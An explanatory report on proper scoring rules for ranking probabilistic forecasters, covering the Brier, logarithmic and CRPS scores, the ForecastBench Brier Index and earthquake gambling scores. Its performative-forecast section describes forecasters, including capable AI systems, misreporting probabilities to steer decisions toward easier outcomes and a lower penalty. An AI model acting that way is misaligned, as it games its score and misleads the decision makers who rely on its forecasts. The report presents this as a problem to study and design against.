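# Proper scoring rules and the ranking of probabilistic forecasters

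## Scoring a probability forecast after the fact

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a whole probability distribution for a quantity, before the outcome is known. A scoring rule is a function that takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a number. Averaging these numbers over a forecaster's track record gives a single score, which people use to rank weather models, epidemic models, human forecasters and AI systems. Statisticians recommend proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

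Researchers have never agreed on whether higher or lower scores should be better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent work treats them as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). From here on, this report also treats scores as penalties, so lower is better and a perfect forecast usually scores zero.

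### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, because it left a 30% chance of a dry day. Rain would not have shown that it was right either, since forecasts of 60% or 95% would also have been consistent with rain. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

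When an event matters, people find it hard to accept that its outcome alone cannot show how good a probability forecast was. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump roughly a 30% chance. After Trump won, many people called it a failure of forecasting, while Silver called the model "highly successful" in remarks quoted by Big Think. The result alone is not enough to establish either judgment.

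More outcomes make forecasting errors easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) consider ten independent events, each with a forecast of 70%. If the forecasts are right, about seven of the events should happen, but the standard error of the proportion that happen is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. Anything from five to nine events happening is therefore consistent with good forecasts, and only gross errors would show. With a thousand such events, the standard error falls to about 0.014, which is small enough to begin to distinguish 70% from 75%.

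US presidential elections are too infrequent to provide a large sample of outcomes. As Gelman and colleagues point out, an outcome that a forecast puts at 1 in 20 should occur about once in 80 years of elections. Counting states separately does not solve this, because the errors in different states can move together, so ten elections in fifty states are not 500 independent tests. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) conclude that assessing the reliability of probabilistic presidential election forecasts may take decades. A weather forecaster who issues a rain probability every morning gets 365 outcomes a year, which makes the forecasts much easier to assess, even if neighbouring days resemble each other.

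Real forecasters also vary their probabilities. A forecaster might say 10% on Monday and 85% on Tuesday, and these forecasts can't be checked against a single success rate. A scoring rule penalizes each forecast separately, whatever its probability, and the penalties can then be averaged.

### Events and quantities

A forecast of an event is a single probability, p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, is a probability distribution over all the values the quantity might take. There are two standard ways to draw this distribution.

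A forecaster's probability density for temperature might be a triangle that rises from zero at 20°C to a peak at 25°C and falls back to zero at 30°C. Probability is the area under the triangle. The total area is 1, which makes the peak 0.2 high. The area between 23°C and 27°C is 0.64, so the forecaster puts 64% on that range. The height at a point is probability per degree, not a probability itself.

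The other drawing is the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the day's high will be at or below each temperature. For the same forecast, the curve starts rising from 0 at 20°C, reaches 0.18 at 23°C, is steepest at 25°C, where it passes 0.5, then reaches 0.82 at 27°C and levels off at 1 by 30°C. The two drawings hold the same information, since the slope of the curve at any temperature is the height of the tent there.

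Both drawings are needed because different scores use different ones. Suppose the temperature reaches 26°C. The logarithmic score depends only on the height of the density tent at 26°C, which is 0.16. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at 26°C. The cumulative curve also gives the probability of a yes/no event at every temperature (in the example, 18% for "23 degrees or colder"), so a rule for scoring events can be extended to quantities.

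### The Brier score, and a ranking of three forecasters

The simplest rule for events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1, the worst possible score, if it is wrong. Nate Silver's 30% forecast for Trump in 2016 scored 0.49, and a forecast that Trump had no chance scored 1. If Hillary Clinton had won, those scores would have been 0.09 and 0.

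Three forecasters each state the chance of rain on five days. Anna looks at the weather maps and gives graded probabilities. Ben looks at the same maps but says only 0% or 100%. Carla ignores the maps and says 30% every day, because in the long run it rains on three days in ten. Each cell shows the stated chance of rain and then the penalty.

| Day | Outcome | Anna | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
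| 1 | rain | 80%: 0.04 | 100%: 0 | 30%: 0.49 |
| 2 | dry | 30%: 0.09 | 0%: 0 | 30%: 0.09 |
| 3 | dry | 10%: 0.01 | 0%: 0 | 30%: 0.09 |
| 4 | rain | 40%: 0.36 | 0%: 1 | 30%: 0.49 |
| 5 | dry | 20%: 0.04 | 0%: 0 | 30%: 0.09 |
| Mean score | | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

Anna ranks first, Ben second and Carla third. Anna and Ben favored the same outcome every day and were both wrong on day 4, so they would tie on a count of correct calls. Ben scored better than Anna on four of the five days, but he ranks below her because his penalty on day 4 was larger than all of hers combined.

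Five days are far too few to rank Anna and Ben. If day 4 had been dry, Ben's mean would be 0 and Anna's 0.068, which would reverse their order. Averaging over more days helps because this kind of luck partly cancels out. On days when the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an average daily penalty of 0.21, and one who says 90% has an average of 0.25. On any single day, the overconfident forecaster will probably have the lower penalty, because it will probably rain. Over a few hundred such days, the same forecaster will almost certainly have the higher mean.

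Carla's forecast is a baseline, a simple reference such as the long-run frequency that takes no skill to issue. Meteorologists call it climatology. For a quantity, the baseline is a distribution. For the highest temperature in Seattle on July 4, for example, Gneiting and Raftery suggest a smoothed version of the local historical record for that date. A mean score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a place where it rains one day in a hundred, someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day will get a mean score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but shows no forecasting ability.

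Brier (1950), which introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also compared forecasts with a baseline. Its example used ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern range. On the modern scale, the ten forecasts averaged 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have averaged 0.21. Nobody could have known that frequency beforehand, so he also tried a long-run figure of 20%, which gives 0.22. The forecaster beat both baselines comfortably, though ten cases don't establish much.

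In general, if a forecaster issues n forecasts P₁, …, Pₙ and the outcomes are y₁, …, yₙ, the mean score under a rule S is

(1/n) × [S(P₁, y₁) + … + S(Pₙ, yₙ)]

and the ranking runs from the lowest mean upwards. Gneiting and Raftery attach a condition: means are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise a low score may just reflect easy questions.

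### Where the idea came from

Arguments over how to verify weather forecasts had run for more than half a century when Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score. Brier thought that part of the trouble was forecasters "playing the system" by issuing whatever would score well instead of what they expected to happen. He offered his score as one that gives them no reason to do this, and wrote that a forecaster who tried to do so anyway would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself". The statistician I. J. Good approached the problem through decision theory. Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, a reprint of his 1952 paper, suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the logarithmic score to that paper. They credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by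 the computer scientist John McCarthy. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled looking for a rule for paying a weatherman, based on his stated probabilities and the actual weather, that would make him report his real probabilities. He also wanted the weatherman to run whatever costly experiments you would have run yourself. His solution was, roughly, to sell the weatherman your business and make a fair side bet with him on the weather.

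Later work made the idea more general. In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Rules for quantities lagged behind rules for events until Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, found a way to build the first from the second. They treated "the result is at most u" as an event, scored the forecast of that event, and added up the scores over every possible value of u. With squared error as the event score, this gives the CRPS. While finishing the report, they learned that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by another route. People usually cite their 1976 journal paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Gneiting and Raftery then characterised proper scoring rules for outcomes of practically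 any kind in a 2005 report, whose journal version appeared in 2007 and became the standard reference.

### Who ranks forecasters this way

Weather services were the first to score probability forecasts and still have the most data. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) reports that the Brier score was then among the most widely used scores for rain probabilities, and that the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified form of it. Modern weather models often produce an ensemble, which is a finite set of simulated values rather than a formula. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, on the World Meteorological Organization's website, covers both ensembles and rain probabilities. For quantities such as temperature, Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular rule in meteorology.

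They also list flood risk, renewable energy, finance and epidemiology among the fields where probabilistic forecasts are now routine. An epidemic forecasting project may collect several models' distributions for next week's hospital admissions, wait for the count, and compare the models' mean scores. Public forecasting platforms score people in the same way. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Tests of AI forecasters also use this method. The system gives probabilities for questions whose answers it cannot look up, and its mean score is listed in a table, sometimes next to those of human forecasters.

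Theory supports treating the top name in each of these tables as the best forecaster only in one special case. Under a proper rule, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, a forecaster who always reported the true distribution would come out ahead of everyone else in the long run. No real competitor always reports the true distribution, and every real track record is finite. So what must hold for the lowest mean score to identify the best forecaster among those who took part?

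## What makes a scoring rule proper

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating their probabilities. If exaggerating does improve the expected score under some other rule, more data makes it more certain that an exaggerating forecaster will rank above an honest one.

### The definition

Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome follows the distribution Q but reports the distribution P. The penalty is S(P, y) when the outcome is y. Averaging this penalty over outcomes drawn from Q gives S(P, Q), the penalty that the forecaster expects. A rule is proper if

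S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every Q and every P. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same.

A scoring rule is proper if no false report has a better expected score than an honest one, and strictly proper if every false report has a worse expected score. A rule that gives every forecaster a penalty of 1 whatever happens is proper, since nobody can gain by lying, but it is useless for ranking them.

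Q can be either the forecaster's belief or the distribution that generates the outcomes. In the second case, a forecaster who always reported the true distribution would get the best average score in the long run. Propriety therefore matters even for a weather model, which has no incentive to misreport.

Propriety also depends on which distributions forecasters may report. Waghmare and Ziegel note, for example, that the CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

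### Squared error and absolute error

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and reports p, expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. On average that is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), because it does not contain p. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. The overconfident rain forecaster in the last section, who said 90% when the chance was 70%, did worse by 0.04 on average because (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

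The absolute error, |p − y|, looks like an equally sensible penalty, and it is easier to explain. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

The expected penalty is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give this argument in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* to show that absolute error is improper. A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below 50%. This can change who ranks first. In the earlier table of three rain forecasters, Anna gave graded probabilities and won on the Brier score, but her mean absolute error of 0.28 puts her second to Ben, who only ever said 0% or 100% and has 0.20.

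Suppose a scoring rule counts correct calls, with a penalty of 0 if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and 1 if it was on the wrong side. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.3 for saying 70%, and the same for saying 51% or 100%. The rule is proper because no false report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because many false reports do equally well. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider this kind of accuracy a sanity check at best for yes/no questions, and found that several papers on AI forecasters report it.

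Scoring rules for forecasts of quantities can also be improper. For example, a temperature forecast could be scored by the height of its density curve at the temperature that occurs, with a minus sign so that lower is better. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives this as an example of an improper rule, because it rewards forecasters for concentrating probability near the peak of what they believe. The triangular forecast from the last section runs from 20°C to 30°C and peaks at 25°C. A forecaster who believes it and reports it has an expected score of about −0.13. If the same forecaster reports that the high will certainly fall between 24.5°C and 25.5°C, with every value in that range equally likely, the expected score improves to −0.19, even though they believe the chance of that range is only 19%.

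### Entropy and divergence

The two terms in the Brier calculation have counterparts for every proper rule. The entropy of a score is the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports the true distribution:

H(Q) = S(Q, Q)

The divergence is the extra expected penalty for reporting P instead:

d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q)

For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)². The entropy is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance, and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. It measures how hard the question is under that score, and no forecaster can score below it on average without better information. The divergence measures the forecaster's error. It is never negative for a proper rule, and for a strictly proper rule it is zero only when p = q.

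If several forecasters answer the same questions, the entropy is the same for all of them. Their expected scores therefore differ only in divergence, which is what a ranking should measure.

Divergence behaves somewhat like a distance, but for most rules it isn't one. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it need not even be symmetric, so the divergence can be larger for reporting P when the truth is Q than for reporting Q when the truth is P. With the Brier score, the two divergences are equal.

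### Where all the proper rules come from

The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper rules, and a single theorem describes all but some badly behaved ones. A regular scoring rule is proper if and only if its penalties come from a concave function, called the entropy, and the tangents to that function. "Regular" means that the entropy is always finite and that no false report has an expected penalty of minus infinity.

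For a yes/no event the theorem is easy to draw. Put the true probability q along the bottom of a graph, from 0 to 1, and the expected penalty up the side. Now fix a report, say 90%. Its expected penalty is

q × S(0.9, 1) + (1 − q) × S(0.9, 0)

which is a straight line in q. The height of the line at the right-hand end is the penalty if the event happens, and the height at the left-hand end is the penalty if it does not. Every possible report has its own line.

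Propriety means that, at each value of q, no line is lower than the line for the report "q". The lower edge of the lines is then a curve whose height is the entropy. The lower edge of any set of straight lines is concave, meaning it bends like an arch. Each line touches the curve at its own report and never passes below it, so it is a tangent.

The construction also runs the other way. Start with any smooth arch H, draw its tangent at p, and read off the penalties at the two ends:

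S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p)

where H′(p) is the slope of the arch at p. The result is a proper rule, because a tangent to an arch never passes below it. With the Brier arch, q(1 − q), the tangent at 0.9 has a slope of −0.8 and touches the arch at a height of 0.09. It reaches 0.01 at the right-hand end and 0.81 at the left-hand end, which are the Brier penalties for a 90% forecast. Above q = 0.7 the tangent is at 0.25 and the arch is at 0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the divergence.

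The same picture explains the two failures above. Counting correct calls has an entropy shaped like a tent with straight sides. All reports above 50% share the same tangent, so the rule gives them the same expected score and is not strictly proper. For absolute error, the expected penalty of an honest forecaster is 2q(1 − q), which is a concave arch, but the lines for individual reports cross it instead of touching it as tangents. At q = 0.6, the line for a report of 70% is at 0.46 and the arch is at 0.48, so a forecaster who believes 60% expects a lower penalty from reporting 70%.

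For other kinds of outcomes, the arch becomes a concave function on a set of probability distributions, and the tangents become supergradients, which serve the same purpose even where the function has a corner. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards rather than penalties, so their function is convex. Their theorem is more general than those of McCarthy and of Hendrickson and Buehler, and its proof takes only a paragraph.

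Every strictly proper rule has its lowest expected penalty when the forecast equals the true probability, but the rules differ in how fast the penalty rises as the forecast moves away from it. In practice, the choice of rule can affect the forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained language models to forecast real events using five proper rules as training objectives. The models differed in calibration, in how they used the probability scale and in the estimated make-up of their errors, but less in overall accuracy. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. The one trained on the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

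### Which changes to a score are safe

People often rescale scores to make them easier to read. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant keeps it proper. So does adding any amount that depends only on the outcome, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect that amount. Brier's original scale, for example, doubles every penalty on the modern scale, and the score is still proper. Gneiting and Raftery add that the sum of two proper rules is proper, and the mean of a proper score over many questions is proper for the same reason.

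Multiplying a proper score by a factor that depends on the outcome can make it improper. For example, if a scorer doubles the Brier penalty whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the event has a 50% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 67%. Meteorologists' skill scores, which divide by a baseline's score, are also generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper.

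Bending the scale is a harder case, and it caught out a group that works on forecasting for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Its researchers Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds wanted a more readable number than the Brier score, whose units are squared probabilities. They proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √(mean Brier score)) × 100%

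A higher index is better, unlike the other scores here. A forecaster who is certain and right every time gets 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is certain and wrong every time gets 0%. The index differs from the percentage of correct calls. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but gets an index of 51%. In the early 2026 figures published with the proposal, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) had a mean Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%, while the best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9%.

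The index is not strictly proper, even though it always rises when the Brier score falls. With a single question, the square root of (p − y)² is |p − y|, so the index is absolute error with the scale reversed so that higher is better. A forecaster who believes 70% should then report 100%. The post first argued that the index must be strictly proper because of its relationship to the Brier score, but the researchers withdrew the claim in an addendum dated 5 March 2026, after two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake.

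The square root distorts the incentive to report honestly, because the average of a square root is not the square root of the average. A forecaster who wants the best expected index minimises the expected value of √(mean Brier score), and the mean Brier score is random until the outcomes are known. With more questions it varies less, so the distortion shrinks. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report was about 72%, which is already close to honest. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, although correlated outcomes make the effective number smaller.

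None of this changed the order of the ForecastBench leaderboard, because the researchers average the Brier scores over all questions before taking the square root. For a fixed set of forecasts and outcomes, a lower mean Brier score therefore always gives a higher index. For the three rain forecasters, averaging first gives Anna 67%, Ben 55% and Carla 50%, the same order as before. Converting each day's score to an index before averaging moves Ben into first place with 80%, ahead of Anna with 72% and Carla with 54%.

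The change did affect the size of gaps. The researchers had estimated when AI would match superforecasters by fitting a straight line to the best AI results over time. Switching from the Brier score to the index moved their estimate from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench still uses the index, adjusted for question difficulty.

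### An improper score for earthquake forecasts

The Brier Index's impropriety did not harm the ranking, but impropriety was a more serious problem in seismology. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability runs forecasting experiments around the world and has used the parimutuel gambling score, among others. This score works like a betting pool. For each cell of a map, every forecaster stakes one unit, split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to their probabilities. Forecasters then share the pot in proportion to the amount they staked on the outcome that occurred.

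The score needed no explicit reference model and could handle forecasters who left parts of the map blank, as some did in a California experiment. But Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that it is improper except when exactly two forecasts compete directly.

If p̄ is the average forecast in the pool, including the forecaster's own, and q is the true probability, then the expected loss of a forecaster who says p is

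−(p − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If the pool's average forecast p̄ is above q, forecasters win money by reporting less than p̄, and a forecast further below p̄ can win more than the correct one. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, and one forecaster reports 0.1% while another reports 0.3%. A third forecaster can beat the correct one by reporting any number below 0.1%, including zero. The range of wrong forecasts that beat the correct one grows as more forecasters join, if the average of the others stays the same.

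Serafini and colleagues then calculated how this affects a ranking. They took 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.1%, and compared a forecast of 0.1% with one that was three times too low. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the expected score difference excluded zero. With the gambling score, when each forecast was scored separately against a reference model that was five times too high, the wrong forecast won 33% of the time and the correct one less than 0.01% of the time. The correct forecast won 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score. With each of these two scores, the wrong forecast won about 0.05% of the time, and the remaining comparisons had no winner. Simulations with more realistic probabilities, taken from a five-year forecast for Italy, showed the same bias in the gambling score.

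Each of those contests against the reference model had only two players, so the score was proper within each one. It became misleading when the winnings from separate contests were combined into one ranking, as Taroni and colleagues did for Italian forecasts in 2014, with the official national model as the reference. The evidence against the score consists of algebra and simulated earthquakes, so it does not show which published rankings were wrong, but Serafini and colleagues urged researchers to reconsider them. They also warned that an authority that picks its model by this score could end up with one that raises false alarms or gives false reassurance, depending on which way the other models err.

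### Three premises behind honest reporting

Even with a strictly proper rule, the argument that forecasters will report what they believe needs three premises:

1. The forecaster wants to minimise their own expected penalty.
2. The forecast does not influence the outcome.
3. The scorer records the outcome correctly.

If all three are true, honesty follows directly from the definition.

The premise requires more than a forecaster who wants a low score. The forecaster has to care about the average penalty itself, not a nonlinear transformation of it such as the Brier Index. Someone who mainly wants to finish first in a tournament also has different incentives, which a later section covers.

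### Forecasts that change the outcome

McCarthy explicitly stated the premise that a forecast does not influence the outcome in 1956. This assumption is safe for rain but less safe for traffic, epidemics or inflation. Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it predicts.

A performative forecast, one that influences the outcome it predicts, sometimes cannot be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised Covid example in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50%, policymakers impose social distancing and there is no wave. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and the wave comes. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving one probability of a wave if policymakers act and another if they don't. They can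 also stick to short horizons, which leave policymakers little time to respond, as at least one Covid forecasting project did.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a proper score may not reward it. The expected penalty is divergence plus entropy, and the proof of propriety assumes that the forecaster can't control the entropy. A forecaster who can influence events can lower their penalty by making outcomes easier to predict.

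Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a manager has to choose between two projects and always picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The real chances are 50% for project A and 25% for project B. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager picks A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager picks B, which halves the chance of success but lowers the expected penalty to 0.19. Nobody can detect the false forecast from the track record, because project A never happened and the forecast for B was accurate.

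Choosing a better proper rule does not solve this in general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for yes/no events where the forecast has only a bounded influence on the outcome, some rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to one that remains accurate after its publication. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. Boeken and colleagues prove more broadly that no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest is proper across all the ways a forecast might affect decisions. Their result also covers conditional forecasts.

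The existing remedies change more than the formula. One is to pay the forecaster according to the decision maker's outcome, so that both want the same choice. This alone does not penalize inaccurate forecasts that still lead to the right decision. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a proper score, small enough that the forecaster never gains overall by causing a worse decision to improve the score. To set its size, the decision maker needs to know roughly how much better the best option is than the next one.

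Another proposal is to score the divergence alone. If the same action leads to several observed outcomes, the scorer can compare the forecast with the observed frequency and correct for sampling noise, which removes the reward for choosing easy questions. This requires at least two outcomes for each action, so it doesn't work for one-off events.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses competition instead. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each one's score is their own penalty minus the average penalty of the others. If one of them steers the decision towards an easy question, everyone's penalty falls, so nobody gains. The earthquake betting pool was also zero-sum, but each forecaster's own report moved the average that set the payouts. Under Hudson's rule, the amount subtracted depends only on the other forecasters and the outcome, so the rule stays proper for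 any given decision. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. In a toy experiment, though, training models against each other removed manipulation they had already learned. Hudson is mainly concerned with capable AI systems whose predictions people act on. In most public rankings, each forecaster probably has little influence on decisions, but that influence will grow if decision makers start following whoever is at the top.

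### Outcomes recorded wrongly

A scoring rule can only compare a forecast with the recorded outcome. If the records contain errors, the rule rewards forecasts of the records.

Suppose a fraction e of all yes/no outcomes gets flipped at random. An event with probability q then ends up recorded as "yes" with probability

e + (1 − 2e)q

If 5% of recorded outcomes are flipped, a forecaster who believes an event has a 95% chance of happening gets the best expected score under any strictly proper rule by reporting the probability that it will be recorded as having happened, which is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905. A forecaster who reports 90% will have a better expected score than one who reports 95%, even though 95% is the event's true probability.

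How much this raises an honest forecaster's expected penalty depends on the rule. With the Brier score, reporting 95% instead of 90.5% adds only 0.002. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive for confident forecasts. At the same error rate, someone who correctly believes 99.9% should report about 95%. Reporting 99.9% instead adds 0.15 to their expected logarithmic penalty but only 0.0025 to their expected Brier penalty.

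Paleka and colleagues worked out a cruder defence for the logarithmic score, which is to keep every forecast within certain limits. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 5% of outcomes are flipped, the best limits are about 9% and 91%. The average gain is small, about 0.005 on a mean penalty of 0.55, because few of the questions have extreme probabilities. It would be larger on a set full of near-certain questions.

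Errors of this size occur. Paleka and colleagues cite repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and an error rate of 1% to 5% in a set of questions that an AI search tool resolved automatically. At a 1% error rate, a forecaster who believes an event is 95% likely should report 94.1%, a difference too small to matter much.

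## The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score

Infinitely many scores are proper. The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are especially common for forecasts of quantities. Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS can reward a forecast for coming close to the outcome, and statisticians still disagree about whether a score should do that.

### The logarithmic score

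If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the logarithmic score is

−ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way. For a quantity, the score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the height of the forecast density at the outcome y. The triangular temperature forecast from the first section has a height of 0.16 at 26°C, so it scores 1.83 if the temperature reaches 26°C.

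A perfect forecast of an event has a logarithmic score of zero, the lowest possible, but the score for a continuous quantity can be negative because a density can be higher than 1. A forecaster who spreads all their probability evenly over a tenth of a degree Celsius has a density of 10 there, and scores −2.30 if the outcome falls inside. The score also depends on the unit. In Fahrenheit, the same probability covers 1.8 times as many degrees, so every density shrinks by that factor and every forecaster's score rises by ln 1.8, or 0.59. The differences between forecasters' scores stay the same, so they are more meaningful than the scores themselves.

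The entropy of the logarithmic score, meaning the expected penalty of someone who reports the true distribution, is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible outcomes have true probabilities q₁, …, qₘ, it is

H(Q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

This is 0.69 for a fair coin, 0.61 for an event with a 70% chance and 0.06 for an event with a 1% chance. The extra expected penalty for reporting p₁, …, pₘ instead is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

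d(P, Q) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For continuous quantities, integrals over the densities replace both sums. The divergence is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = pᵢ/qᵢ gives Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0, and the divergence is the negative of the left side. The two sides are equal only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ, so the score is strictly proper. Unlike the Brier divergence, this divergence is not symmetric. Forecasting 90% when the true probability is 70% worsens the average score by 0.15, while forecasting 70% when the true probability is 90% worsens it by 0.12.

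Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so a forecaster's total logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Statisticians call this product the likelihood. Maximum likelihood, the classical way to fit a statistical model to data, chooses the model under which the data were most probable. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, this is equivalent to minimising the logarithmic score.

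In the rain example from the first section, Anna gave probabilities of 80%, 70%, 90%, 40% and 80% to what happened on the five days, and their product is 0.161. Carla, who always said 30%, gets 0.031. The weather was 5.2 times as likely under Anna's forecasts as under Carla's, and their mean logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 0.70. Ben said 0% on day 4 and it rained, so his product is zero and his mean score is infinite, and it will stay infinite however accurate his later forecasts are. He therefore ranks last of the three, although he came second on the Brier score.

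### When the impossible happens

There is a good case for the infinite penalty, since a single outcome can prove a forecast of 0% wrong. But it also allows one careless zero or one data error to decide a ranking.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention solved this problem in its FluSight influenza forecasting challenge by capping the penalty at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the capped score is no longer proper. For a yes/no event, a forecaster who puts the chance below about 1 in 8,000 gets a better expected score by reporting zero, because the cap limits the penalty if the event happens. The gain on any one event is tiny, though, and the cap keeps every forecaster in the ranking.

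The logarithmic score can also be misleadingly good. Gneiting and Raftery describe this problem in a prediction competition in April 2005, where participants gave densities for outcomes that could take only certain values. If a weather station reports whole degrees, for example, a forecaster can squeeze the probability for each degree into a spike a thousandth of a degree wide, centred on the whole number. This makes the density at the reported temperature about a thousand times higher and improves the score by lowering it 6.9, but adds no information about the weather. Scoring the probabilities of the whole-degree readings instead of densities prevents this, as does using the CRPS.

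### Three equal forms of the CRPS

The CRPS measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative curve F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The symbol 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. At any threshold x, the squared gap is the Brier score for the event "at most x", so the CRPS is the sum over thresholds that Matheson and Winkler proposed. If the quantity can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS is the ordinary Brier score.

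Its propriety also comes from the Brier score. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, expands the square and shows that, if the true cumulative distribution is G, the expected CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

This is the Brier calculation from the last section, repeated at every threshold. The integral of (F − G)² is the divergence, which is zero only if the forecast is right, and the integral of G(1 − G) is the entropy. This divergence is symmetric, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

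A second formula uses distances. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E stands for the average over draws, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The continuous ranked probability score penalizes a forecaster by the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Without the subtracted term, which rewards a more spread-out forecast, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the median.

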